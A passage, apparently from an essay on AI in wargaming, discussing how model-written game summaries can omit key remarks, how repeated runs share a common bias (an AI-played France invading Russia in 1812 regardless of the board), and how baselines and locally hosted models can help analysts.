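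There were no human analyses for comparison, and a limit of 3,000 words forced the models to leave things out, so a busy staff might not do better. The result still matters to anyone who summarises games with AI, especially a planning staff that builds on the analysis. Checking a statement in a summary against the transcript is fairly easy, but finding an omission requires reading the whole transcript. A summary could easily omit the one remark that explains why the tanker had no escort. An analyst would do better to ask the model directly about the tanker and have it quote the players, although that works only for questions the analyst thinks to ask.

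AI's clearest benefit has been the ability to repeat games and questions many times, as the 380,000 answers in the nuclear benchmark show. But as with the missile table, more runs do not remove a bias that every run shares. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, the AI playing France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of the situation on the board, apparently because it was reproducing what happened historically.

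To find such a bias, analysts have to compare the model with a baseline, such as other models, human players or the mathematically best strategy. League and Dawson suggest running the model on the laboratory's own computers so that it stays the same throughout a study, which would also make it easier to play classified scenarios. But the most advanced commercial models, which may be the ones decision-makers use, might not be available that way.
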